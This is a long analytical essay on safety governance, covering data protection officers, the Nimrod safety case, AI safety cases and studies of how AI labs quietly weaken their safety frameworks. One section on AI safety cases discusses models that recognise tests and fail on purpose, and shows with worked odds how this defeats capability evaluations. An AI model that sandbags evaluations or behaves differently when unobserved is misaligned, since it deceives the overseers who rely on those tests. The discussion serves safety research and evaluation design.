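Researchers disagree about what to do. Waldman told the privacy blog TeachPrivacy that "the very approach is flawed", because corporate structures co-opt the people meant to carry out internal governance. Bamberger and Mulligan would strengthen those people's position. Gulati-Gilbert, Weitzner and Liccardi interviewed ten privacy experts for *Privacy Law in Practice*. They see grounds for both optimism and alarm in the earlier fieldwork, which found a growing number of knowledgeable professionals whose organisations get in their way. The German evidence seems to favour strengthening data protection officers, provided they get real protection and not just a title. If an AI lab appoints a senior safety officer who is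 easy to dismiss and has no outside ally, it has copied only part of the German arrangement.

### What companies told regulators

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's privacy regulators. In 2023, 25 of them investigated whether data protection officers had the position and resources that the GDPR requires. Most used a common questionnaire, and 17,490 of 61,962 recipients completed it. The results appear in the EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). In the median country:

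- 46% of officers worked full time
- 34% were shared among several organisations
- 46% reported to top management only once or twice a year, which was the most common answer
- 70% had the task of monitoring how impact assessments were carried out, though in one country the figure was 31%

In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said that nobody expected the officer to report to top management at all.

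Independence was also a problem at senior level. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2023 that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. Yet in seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said their officer belonged to top management. On average, about 36% said the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments, which can leave officers checking their own work. Standing therefore requires more than seniority, because an officer who runs part of the business has access to the board but also an interest in defending that business's products.

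Several regulators reported that organisations generally followed their officers' advice, and no more than 4.35% of respondents in any country said that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. Ten regulators found their national results broadly positive or satisfactory, while four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient.

These answers probably overstate compliance. Officers completed only 2,382 of the questionnaires, and organisations completed the rest. Only 12 of the 15,108 organisations admitted lacking a legally required officer, a number the EDPB considers highly unlikely to be accurate. Organisations under formal investigation also gave more positive answers about compliance than those in large anonymous surveys. They may have been more guarded because they could be punished, although the regulators had also picked different kinds of organisation.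 The questionnaire did not ask about an organisation's size or the data it handled, so nobody can tell how many of the part-time officers had too little time.

The campaign group noyb asked more than a thousand privacy professionals a more direct question, and reported in January 2024 that 74% thought a regulator who visited an average company would find relevant violations. People who answer a campaign group's survey may be unusually dissatisfied. But this result doesn't contradict the other survey's more positive one, because a company can follow most of its officer's advice and still break the law.

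### Consent pop-ups, which anyone can inspect

Outsiders usually can't see a company's impact assessments, but they can see the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues collected the notices that the five leading suppliers provided to popular UK websites. They checked 680 sites against three minimum conditions: consent had to be explicit, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be pre-ticked. Only 11.8% met all three. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

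Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020), in *Circumvention by design*, examined notices from 300 news outlets by hand for "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. They found them on 297 of the sites, according to the systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). This total isn't directly comparable with a count of rule violations, because a design can be manipulative without clearly breaking a rule.

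Many of these websites were breaking the rules, and inspections and fines can help reduce such violations. *Cookiescanner* (2023), which presents a tool for checking notices automatically, mentions a €150 million fine against Google for showing the option to refuse only after an extra click. The 2020 figures may therefore make today's notices look worse than they are.

Once enforcement gets companies to follow the consent rules, compliance can start to substitute for judgment. A notice with equally large accept and reject buttons and no pre-ticked boxes could satisfy the rules, but a person who meets dozens of these notices a week will probably click whatever makes them disappear. The company then has a valid record of consent from someone who never considered the question. Automated tools that count missing buttons across thousands of sites can't detect this.

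### Do impact assessments protect anyone?

Impact assessments have no equivalent of the pop-up counts, partly because the GDPR doesn't require companies to publish their assessments. In 2024, Leonardo Horn Iwaya and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of privacy impact assessments and found little evidence that the assessments work, along with contradictory results and weak research designs. British research cited by Bamberger and Mulligan found that people considered assessments more effective when they were done early enough to change the system. This supports the careful version of the parcel company's assessment, but it measures what participants thought of the process, not whether anyone's privacy was better protected.

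A regulator could find out more than an interviewer can by drawing a random sample of assessments, comparing each one's first draft with the released product, and checking a year later which harms had occurred and whether the assessment had identified them. This method would miss harms that nobody noticed, but it would show how often assessments changed a product and whether those that did identified the eventual harms more accurately.

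The EU has been considering how to make compliance cheaper. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to free most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of how they use data, unless the use is likely to be high-risk. In November 2025 it proposed EU-wide lists of the activities that do and don't need an impact assessment, and a common template and method for the assessments. Both proposals needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

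Exempting a small company from routine record-keeping could free its data protection officer to spend time on the one project that might hurt people. A common template would let regulators and researchers compare assessments across companies for the first time, but it would also make hurried assessments faster to produce. Its value would depend largely on whether it included questions about what the company had changed as a result of the assessment and who had objected.

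## Safety cases: from accident inquiries to AI models

In a safety case, the operator of a dangerous system makes a claim about it and argues for that claim in whatever form suits the system. A common template for impact assessments, by contrast, would tell every company which questions to answer. The Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air regulator, won't supply a template for safety cases because people could fill one in with very little thought, according to its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. British industry has used safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to borrow the method. One of its best-documented failures involved a safety case that three organisations had treated as finished.

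### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case combines a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. The claim must specify a use and a setting, since an aircraft that is safe on patrol over the sea may not be safe over a battlefield. Every argument makes assumptions, which a careful author writes down.

An operator might claim, for example, that a gas leak on its oil platform won't kill anyone in the living quarters. It argues that detectors will shut off the gas before much of it builds up, and that if the gas catches fire anyway, a fire wall will hold until the crew has left. It cites tests on the detectors, a trial in which the same type of wall withstood flames for two hours, and a drill in which the crew got off in forty minutes. The argument holds only if nothing damages the wall first, no more fuel arrives from elsewhere, and the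 crew can reach the lifeboats.

The claim could be false even if all the test results are accurate. An engineer who knows the platform might point out that the trial exposed the wall only to flames, while leaking gas can also explode. She can make that objection because the operator has written down what the wall is supposed to do. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York whose work the manual draws on heavily, observed that companies often neglect the argument, presenting large amounts of evidence without explaining how it bears on safety.

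In a large case, engineers break the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence, and often draw the result as a tree diagram. They should revise the case whenever the system or its use changes. Whoever wants to operate the system bears the burden of proof. Before the Challenger launch, that burden fell instead on the Morton Thiokol engineers who objected.

### Why Britain turned to safety cases after Piper Alpha

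On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. The leaking gas exploded and broke through walls that could withstand fire but not a blast. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into pipelines that fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had waited in the living quarters to be rescued.

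According to the government's statement in Hansard (1990), inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found a number of faults, and the operator, Occidental, had been convicted over some of them. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, thought this system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the old approach as one set of rigid rules for every installation, enforced by inspection.

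Cullen proposed that each operator identify the hazards on its own platform, show how it would control them, and submit the result to a regulator who would keep reviewing it. Regulations followed in 1992. Nuclear and chemical plants already worked in a similar way. Cullen wanted the operator to demonstrate its safety to itself as well as to the regulator, and he wanted the work to be organised by the people who would suffer if something failed. Having to explain why a platform is safe makes the operator work out what could go wrong, whereas an operator that only has to follow rules can stop thinking once it has met them.

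Like other management-based regulation, this gives companies a lot of discretion. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the offshore regime, argued that the oil industry used that discretion for its own ends, and that companies resisted any specific target as "old-fashioned" and promoted "modern goal-setting" regulation because it left so much up to them. Thirty years after Piper Alpha, some safety engineers complained that operators had come to treat the safety case as another regulatory demand to tick off.

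### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On September 2, 2006, after Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air over Afghanistan, fuel came into contact with a hot-air pipe and started a fire in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. The aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry.

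The danger had built up in stages. The manufacturer fitted the pipe in about 1969, added a cooling system that used it in about 1979, and made the air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. From 2002 the Ministry of Defence required safety cases for military aircraft, and Haddon-Cave considered the Nimrod's safety case the best opportunity to notice that fuel and heat could meet. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the work and carried out the last phase, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

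The Military Aviation Authority lists several badly wrong statements in the safety case about the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft.

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire there | That area had neither detection nor suppression |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
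| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, could have corrected most of this. But they had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few knew it existed, Haddon-Cave told a conference of nuclear engineers (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). The analysts also missed one hazard. During refuelling, a valve in front of the hot pipe could release fuel, which could run back along the outside of the aircraft and enter through the joints. This had happened in service before, and Haddon-Cave thought it was the most likely source of the fuel that burned.

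Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the Review's executive summary, covers the handover of BAE Systems' work in 2004. The company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only vague recommendations for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team, which had given the project to a fairly junior person, signed off the reports without reading them carefully. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

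Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. People who think they already know the answer tend to treat the analysis as paperwork. Those preparing the safety case searched old design records for proof that the aircraft was safe, which Haddon-Cave compared to archaeology, and had little reason to inspect the pipe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* cites the Review's point that anyone judging only by past incidents could have called Challenger and Piper Alpha safe the day before each disaster.

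The thirty-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The Nimrod did not have its permanent refuelling equipment for roughly the first twenty of those years, and the air force only began using the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. Mechanics had known about fuel leaks for decades, and because the leaks hadn't caused a disaster, they came to look normal, much as O-ring damage had at NASA. In November 2004 a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, and nobody considered what that meant for the safety case.

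Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash. BAE Systems replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the fuel's exact route is uncertain, but the danger did not depend on that route. George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", Army Technology reported.

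People broke the procedures as well as letting them replace judgment. The ministry's team did not follow its own safety plan, and QinetiQ's approval went against the regulations. A firm rule against anyone signing while a potentially catastrophic hazard is open would probably have stopped the handover. The team later closed H73 by calling it tolerable, a failure of judgment that the rule would not have prevented.

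Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry write its own safety cases, keep them short, give crews and mechanics a major role, and rename them "Risk Cases". In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority as a separate regulator. The new name didn't last, and some of the improvement was lost too. The authority later found that safety cases were too often collections of evidence that weren't connected to a claim. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

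### Safety work that cannot change anyone's mind

In 2017 the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander named this kind of failure *probative blindness*. It occurs when a safety activity raises people's confidence more than its findings justify. A search through old design papers is an example if it would have produced the same reassuring documents whether or not the aircraft was dangerous.

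Probability theory makes the point exact. After a result comes in, the odds that a system is unsafe equal the earlier odds multiplied by

P(result if the system is unsafe) / P(result if the system is safe)

When the result is equally likely either way, this ratio is 1 and everyone should stay as worried as before. But people often finish such work feeling better, because they have worked hard and produced a thick report. A manager can guard against this by asking, before the work begins, what finding would keep the aircraft on the ground, because the work tests safety only if someone can name such a finding.

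Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people asked to make the case that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She preferred to have analysts show how the system could be unsafe. She also cited the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies submarines against specific requirements and accepts only objective evidence. The Navy created it after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, and has not lost a certified submarine since.

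Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Kelly himself lists seven traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final, when changes would cost too much and they can only make excuses for what they have built. Another is a shortage of people skilled enough to criticise a case. He would start the work early and make sure that someone with that skill challenges it. Haddon-Cave, despite his anger about the Nimrod, called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

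The best reply that defenders of safety cases have to Leveson is that engineers make optimistic assumptions under any system, and a safety case at least records them. The claim about fire suppression was in a document, and a mechanic could have refuted it in a minute if anyone had shown it to him. The reply therefore depends on someone showing such claims to people who can check them. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, warned of the "false comfort" of compliance and consensus, and said he believed in having an awkward person at the back of the room. When the people writing a safety case want approval and nobody equally skilled opposes them, Leveson's objection seems to me very hard to answer.

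*Correction: the last sentence above should end "Leveson's objection is very hard to answer".*

There is little good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the British safety regulator HSE, drew on five studies, but it came only three years after the regulations, too soon to measure an effect on disasters that happen decades apart. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an academic assessment, called the regulations a major step in the right direction but found gaps, including in how they dealt with managers' behaviour and quantitative risk assessment.

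A comparison between countries is more encouraging, though limited. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. But the European figure includes Norway, which does not require a British-style safety case. Rates of individual deaths, such as those from falls or helicopter crashes, may also be a poor guide to the chance of another Piper Alpha.

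### A safety case for an AI model

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an *inability* argument, in which the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. For example, a developer might claim that a model it offers through its website would not significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. The developer would argue that making one involves several hard stages, that novices usually fail at some of them, and that the model can't get a novice through them.

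| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A novice has to get through certain hard stages | Specialists' list of the stages | The list covers the routes a real attacker might take |
| A model that fails the test tasks can't help with those stages | Specialists' comparison of the tasks with the stages | The tasks are no harder than the help a novice needs |
| The model fails the test tasks | 40 attempts at the main task, with no success | The testers drew out the model's best performance |
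| Users will get no more from the model than the testers did | Tests on the version the developer will release | The model does not hold back during tests |

A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would still fail forty times in a row about one time in twenty, so forty failures are not conclusive. A user who asked that model thirty times would have a nearly 90% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. That figure probably overstates the danger from novices, who may not be able to tell the good answer from the bad ones. It understates the danger if users find better prompts or tools than the testers had. In the first year of Anthropic's framework, some evaluations lacked basic elicitation. That lapse would undermine the third row of the table without changing the recorded test results.

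Testing can't fix an incomplete list of threats. The specialists may have pictured one novice using one model, when the real attacker is a group with a trained member or a person who combines several models. The Nimrod's analysts likewise never rated the hazard from its fuel valve because they had not listed it. According to the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has seen the same fault in safety cases from several industries. More specialists and more scenarios make a gap less likely, but the developer can't prove that none remains, and it has no list at all for novel alignment failures.

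The last assumption in the table has become harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The odds formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% suspicion that its model has the dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it fails only 10% of the time.

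| Chance that a capable model spots the test and fails on purpose | Remaining chance that the model has the ability, after it fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 6% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the developer has learned nothing, no matter how many tests it ran. This is probative blindness again, but caused by the system under test rather than the testers' attitude.

A model that recognises a test may still perform as well as it can, and developers have some ways to check. Brief extra training on a task often brings out an ability that a model has been hiding. It is harder to check how a model would behave when it believes nobody is watching. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model mentioned being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations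 of being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. A safety case that relies on good behaviour in tests therefore needs separate evidence that the model behaves the same way outside them.

### What Anthropic learned by writing one

An inability argument stops working once a model gains the ability, or once the developer can no longer tell whether it has. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One of them, Anthropic, activated the protections that its policy then called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These were stronger defences against misuse for weapons and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

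Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed the new safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. The company had previously argued that the model couldn't help, but now argued that people who wanted this help would find it very hard to get. Its evidence covered the classifiers that screen dangerous exchanges, its methods for finding and fixing new ways around them, and its security controls.

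Holden Karnofsky worked on the report and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he found it useful to write everything down because this meant gathering information from many parts of the company. Afterwards, he writes, Anthropic understood much better where its biggest weaknesses were and which parts of its argument mattered most. The report also influenced later decisions. When colleagues discussed exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers worked, somebody would often point out that the company would have to explain this in its next update.

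This is close to what Cullen had hoped for. The staff who wrote the report knew how the safeguards worked, and other staff remembered the report when they wanted to change something. The Nimrod's safety case had neither advantage. But Karnofsky is describing his own work at his own company, and he doesn't report how often staff dropped a change because they would have had to explain it.

Karnofsky's account of the security measures is less flattering. Some people believed the ASL-3 standard meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others thought it meant something easier. He considers the harder version unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably met the easier one even without the limits on outgoing data that had been a main focus of its work. A clear top-level claim would have exposed this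 disagreement at the start.

Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" between showing that a risk is low and showing that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A failed safety case doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Under Cullen's system that wouldn't matter much, because an operator who can't make the case can't operate. A lab that applies the same burden of proof to itself might have to stop for years and be unable to convince anyone else that it had a good reason.

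### Safety cases and risk reports

Karnofsky thinks the need to meet a standard had begun to distort Anthropic's assessments. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced the company to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

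In his view, a safety case starts from the premise that the developer has met a particular standard, whereas a *risk report* describes the current level of risk, whatever it is. Anthropic's August 2026 report is a risk report. Authors who don't have to reach a particular conclusion should find it easier to be honest.

Haddon-Cave had proposed the name "Risk Case" for much the same reason. He worried that people who set out to prove an aircraft safe would stop looking for reasons it might not be. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had likewise advised engineers to argue that they had controlled the risks, since no system is absolutely safe.

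Karnofsky's contrast holds for many safety cases as companies write them, but not for the method in principle. An operator can try to make a safety case and fail, and Kelly wanted engineers to start early so that they could still change the design if this happened. The pressure Karnofsky felt came from what would follow if Anthropic could not meet the standard. Switching to risk reports would not remove that pressure if a bad report had the same consequences. The people who write a risk report also work for a company that wants to release its model, so they still have a reason to be optimistic.

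The British military system still requires the person responsible for an aircraft to show that its risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Anthropic's risk report has no equivalent standard. The company could candidly report a high risk, argue that the benefits justify it and go ahead. An honest list of the Nimrod's unresolved hazards would have been far more useful than the safety case the ministry signed, but someone would still have had to ground the aircraft or move the pipe.

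The ministry also separated the people who prepare a safety argument from those who decide whether to accept it. Anthropic does both jobs internally. A lab could keep its risk reports candid and still have a standard to meet if an outside body decided how much risk was acceptable.

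## How AI labs' safety frameworks change when they are revised

An AI lab sets the standard in its own safety framework and can later change it. Some revision is necessary, because a lab that never updated its framework would be checking its 2026 models against the risks it imagined in 2023. But a lab can also change a rule to avoid delaying an upcoming release, and an outsider who reads only the new version can't tell why the rule changed.

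### What the frameworks promise

Twelve developers published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company defines how much risk it will tolerate and whether internal auditors have a role. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

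Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk, often because it relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they had not yet done. Many used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

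These scores measure what a company has written down, and a company might search hard for unknown risks without promising to. The criteria come from a risk management proposal that several of the same researchers had published earlier. Companies score higher if they specify safeguards in advance, which is hard to do for a novel alignment failure. The low scores therefore show that companies have made few commitments that outsiders can hold them to, but the companies may still be managing risk carefully.

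### Counting the changes that companies don't announce

Stelling and colleagues noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions, and pointed out that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, then measured how much of the change the companies themselves reported. The study compares twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

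For each pair, Zhu listed the commitments in the older version and looked for their counterparts in the newer one. A change counts as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

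| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Company's own account | Zhu's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Don't release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
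| Google DeepMind | Threshold gives a doubling of AI progress as an example | Threshold gives no number | Describes its thresholds as "sharpened" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI | Continue to enable access for outside researchers and governments | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Doesn't mention it | Silent |

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that a company does not identify in its account of a revision. Companies gave an account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 unmentioned. The strict count treats partly announced changes as silent, which gives a rate of (134 + 118)/392, or 64%. The lenient count includes only unmentioned changes, which gives 118/392, or 30%.

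xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. In one, it dropped a requirement that its models be dishonest less than half the time on a particular benchmark and replaced it with a general criterion. Meta once replaced the text of its framework without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available.

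Microsoft had promised a discussion every six months, and said it changed the schedule to match regulation. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess their frameworks at least once a year. Microsoft seems to have weakened a voluntary commitment to bring it closer to the legal minimum.

Long explanations of revisions were not always complete. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy but, on a strict count, did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave a smaller share unidentified, though eight revisions are too few to be confident about this. The most reliable account was a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, while its two written summaries did not identify two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for most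 of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

The rate also depends on the unit counted. A changelog can mention a section but leave several commitments in it unexplained. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%.

### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. If the 173 new commitments were included and all counted as strengthenings, the share would be 48%, although one deleted promise to pause could easily matter more than ten new promises to publish something. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

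Anthropic made 103 of the 230 weakenings, even though its framework scored highest in the earlier study. It had made more commitments than the other labs, so it had more to weaken. Excluding Anthropic, the share is still 67%.

Zhu's method doesn't measure whether the earlier commitment was a good one. Anthropic's switch to six-monthly testing, for example, counts as a loosening even though it gave staff time for better tests. The 75% figure is good evidence that labs' written commitments have often become looser, but it doesn't show whether their models became more dangerous as a result.

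Companies were also less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu reads this pattern as decoupling, because structural secrecy would hide good and bad news at similar rates, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to deceive. The people who write changelogs may just mention new measures more often because they are proud of them.

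The case for decoupling is weaker than those two percentages suggest, because the gap almost disappears on the lenient count. Companies failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, and chance could easily produce that difference. They seem to have mentioned both about equally often but described the weakenings more vaguely, as when DeepMind called its thresholds "sharpened". The strict gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. If either direction were equally likely, at least seven would match only 3.5% of the time, but some of these comparisons rest on as few as two strengthenings.

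All of this evidence also comes from documents. Zhu compares a company's rules with the company's own description of them, not with its daily work. When a lab deletes a promise it wasn't keeping, it weakens its framework but also reduces its decoupling, the gap between its rules and its practice.

### How reliable the coding is

Anthropic's Claude models did the first reading of the 710 commitments, deciding what had changed and whether the company had disclosed the change. Claude models also did the independent checks. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases. No other human coded the texts, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation.

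The checks measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two Claude models that had not taken part in the first reading scored above 0.9 on whether a change was material and which way it went, but only about 0.6 on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 to draw even tentative conclusions.

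The strict rate nevertheless looks fairly stable. On a shared sample, these two models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes. The lenient rate is much less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. We can therefore be more confident that companies did not fully explain well over half of the changes than that they left any particular share unmentioned.

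Agreement among Claude models is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, because related models may misread a text in the same way. Anthropic, which makes these models, is also one of the companies they were used to assess. Zhu has published the texts and codes, so a few human readers could check a sample without repeating the study. Even a perfect count would not show whether 64% is unusual, because nobody has measured safety rules in other industries the same way.

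### How Anthropic's promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, included a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The October 2024 version said that if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Executives could approve temporary measures if they gave the same level of assurance.

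Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) nonetheless described the company as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu classifies the change as a silent weakening, which is fair for the sentence about pausing, but the broader commitment remained for a while. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also required Anthropic to pause training if a new model matched one that needed stronger security than was in place.

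Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the general promise in February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic explained that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that it might not be able to build the later safeguards alone. It had considered defining those safeguards to be easy to achieve, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose. That option would have preserved the appearance of a strict framework, so Anthropic deserves some credit for rejecting it.

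Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework already allowed exceptions to its restrictions. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen them only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let the company consider weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it weakened them, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

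Anthropic's safety framework previously started from strong future safeguards, which the company could relax if competitors did not match them. Version 3.0 starts from the safeguards Anthropic already has, and commits it to stronger ones mainly if it has a clear lead or if competitors adopt them at a similar cost. It also turned protection against governments stealing Anthropic's models into a recommendation to the industry, and dropped a requirement to make an affirmative case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher.

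### Karnofsky's argument against fixed consequences

Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, had helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He is therefore defending his own work at his employer, although he says the views are his own. He also saw decisions that outsiders didn't, and some of what he reports is unflattering to Anthropic.

His main objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that fixed consequences distorted the company's risk assessment, because he felt pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the next thresholds. He thought that slowing down while competitors continued would badly damage the company and do the public little good. A rule that forces a slowdown makes it hardest for the company to be honest about risk when it most needs to be.

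He also warns that people who think a safeguard is unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. He presents this as a general danger of rigid commitments and gives no clear example of it at Anthropic. The concern is still plausible because it matches the research findings on privacy reviews and English intensive-care units.

Karnofsky gives specific evidence that the rules misdirected effort. Most of the work to satisfy the policy fell to the people who cared most about safety, who might have had better things to do. The security standard focused attention on preventing theft of model weights, and he worries that this led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. For the next level, staff expected to need protection against state-backed hackers within about two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic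 way to achieve that without something close to a halt, so teams could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked in one important case. Anthropic wanted to stop people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons through *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Researchers prioritized classifiers that screen for such exchanges, largely because the policy required this kind of protection. Other staff then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get outside platforms to use the same protections.

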